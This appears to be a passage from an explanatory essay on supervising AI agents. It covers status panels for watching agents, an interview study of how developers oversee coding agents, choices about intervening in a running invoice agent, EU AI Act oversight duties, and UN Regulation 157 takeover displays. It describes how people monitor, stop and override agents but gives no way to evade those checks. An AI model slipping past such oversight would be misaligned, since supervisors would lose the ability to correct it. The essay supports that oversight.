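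Sidecar's list of decisions would probably suit a panel best if it opened from a tile. The supervisor would then see the list only after deciding to visit an agent, just as Sidekick's replay appears when someone returns to one. Six participants also described having to keep checking on the agent while they did something else. A plain status tile could spare them that without listing any decisions.

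### How developers oversee agents

Outside the laboratory, people may hardly watch their agents at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. They identified four kinds of oversight:

- Setting limits before the agent starts, such as listing files it must never delete.
- Planning the work together with the agent.
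- Monitoring it while it runs.
- Reviewing the result afterwards.

Developers talked most about review and rarely monitored the agent. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was usually because the run had gone on unusually long or taken too many turns. A gauge like the one suggested earlier for the invoices could give the same clue by showing elapsed time instead of pace.

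Developers who spotted a problem found it hard to correct. One said that giving an agent new directions doesn't get it back on track, so the only remedy is to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A message box on a tile may therefore give developers less control than it appears to. The difficulty of correcting agents might also help explain why ParallelPilot made problems easier to notice without significantly increasing developers' sense of control, though neither study tested this link.

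Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the code. They treated passing tests as proof that it was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, which is weak evidence if both make the same mistakes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code, an office example of the out-of-the-loop problem. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code just to change something like a font size.

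Twelve of the 17 people interviewed in July and August 2025 worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewees also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think made monitoring unnecessary. People whose agents run for hours may watch more closely, or may want to but be unable to.

### Choosing what to do

Stopping and restarting an agent can be the wrong response even when the panel is right. At 14:20 the invoice agent has 23 invoices left at two minutes each, and the payment run is at 15:00. If it carries on, it will finish 20 of them in time. If the supervisor takes five minutes to stop it and rewrite the instructions, it will finish only 17. The new run also has to begin at the twenty-sixth invoice, or the company may pay 25 suppliers twice.

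The supervisor could enter the last three invoices by hand, provided the agent can be relied on to skip them. Or they could call the accounts department and ask for the payment run to start at 15:10, which takes a minute and requires nothing from the agent. The panel can help by showing the shortfall ("3 INVOICES SHORT AT 15:00") instead of just an amber tile with a restart button.

Before returning to their own task, the supervisor needs to know that their intervention worked. If the tile stays amber for two minutes after they type a password, they will keep looking back at it. A brief confirmation such as "LOGGED IN 14:23" lets them stop checking.

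### The EU AI Act

European law will require some organisations to prepare for these interventions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An agent that enters invoices would not normally count. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

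- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A passive panel could help with the first of these and perhaps the third, but it would not satisfy Article 14, because people cannot use it to stop or override the system. Meeting the requirement for a safe state also takes more than a button that kills the program. For example, an agent halfway through rejecting 200 applicants would need to stop without leaving some of them with the wrong letter.

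Article 26 covers the organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A panel would make the monitoring easier, but the organisation would still have to provide the training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to watch a screen continuously, so regular glances might be enough for a slow system whose decisions are easy to reverse.

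Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duties to clash with the shortcuts developers now use to save time.

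### UN Regulation 157

The rules for automated lane keeping are much more specific about displays. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires an ambient status display in cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The car must show that the system is active with a dedicated visual signal. Part of that signal has to be easy to perceive in peripheral vision and close to the driver's line of sight to the road, for example as a light on the rim of the steering wheel. It stays constant during normal operation and has to change, for instance by flashing or switching colour, when the driver must take over.

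A passive display would meet that part of the regulation but not the rest. A request to take over must include a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal, and it must escalate within four seconds. The car must also check that the driver is available to respond and cut off any films or games on its own screens when it issues the request. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car slows to a stop in a controlled way, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

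Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in simulators but less than the 15 seconds Schwarz mentions for regaining control, so the regulation does not rely on every driver being quick enough. Most agents have no equivalent, but an agent about to pay an unusually large invoice could ask the supervisor, repeat the request more insistently, and hold the payment if nobody answered.
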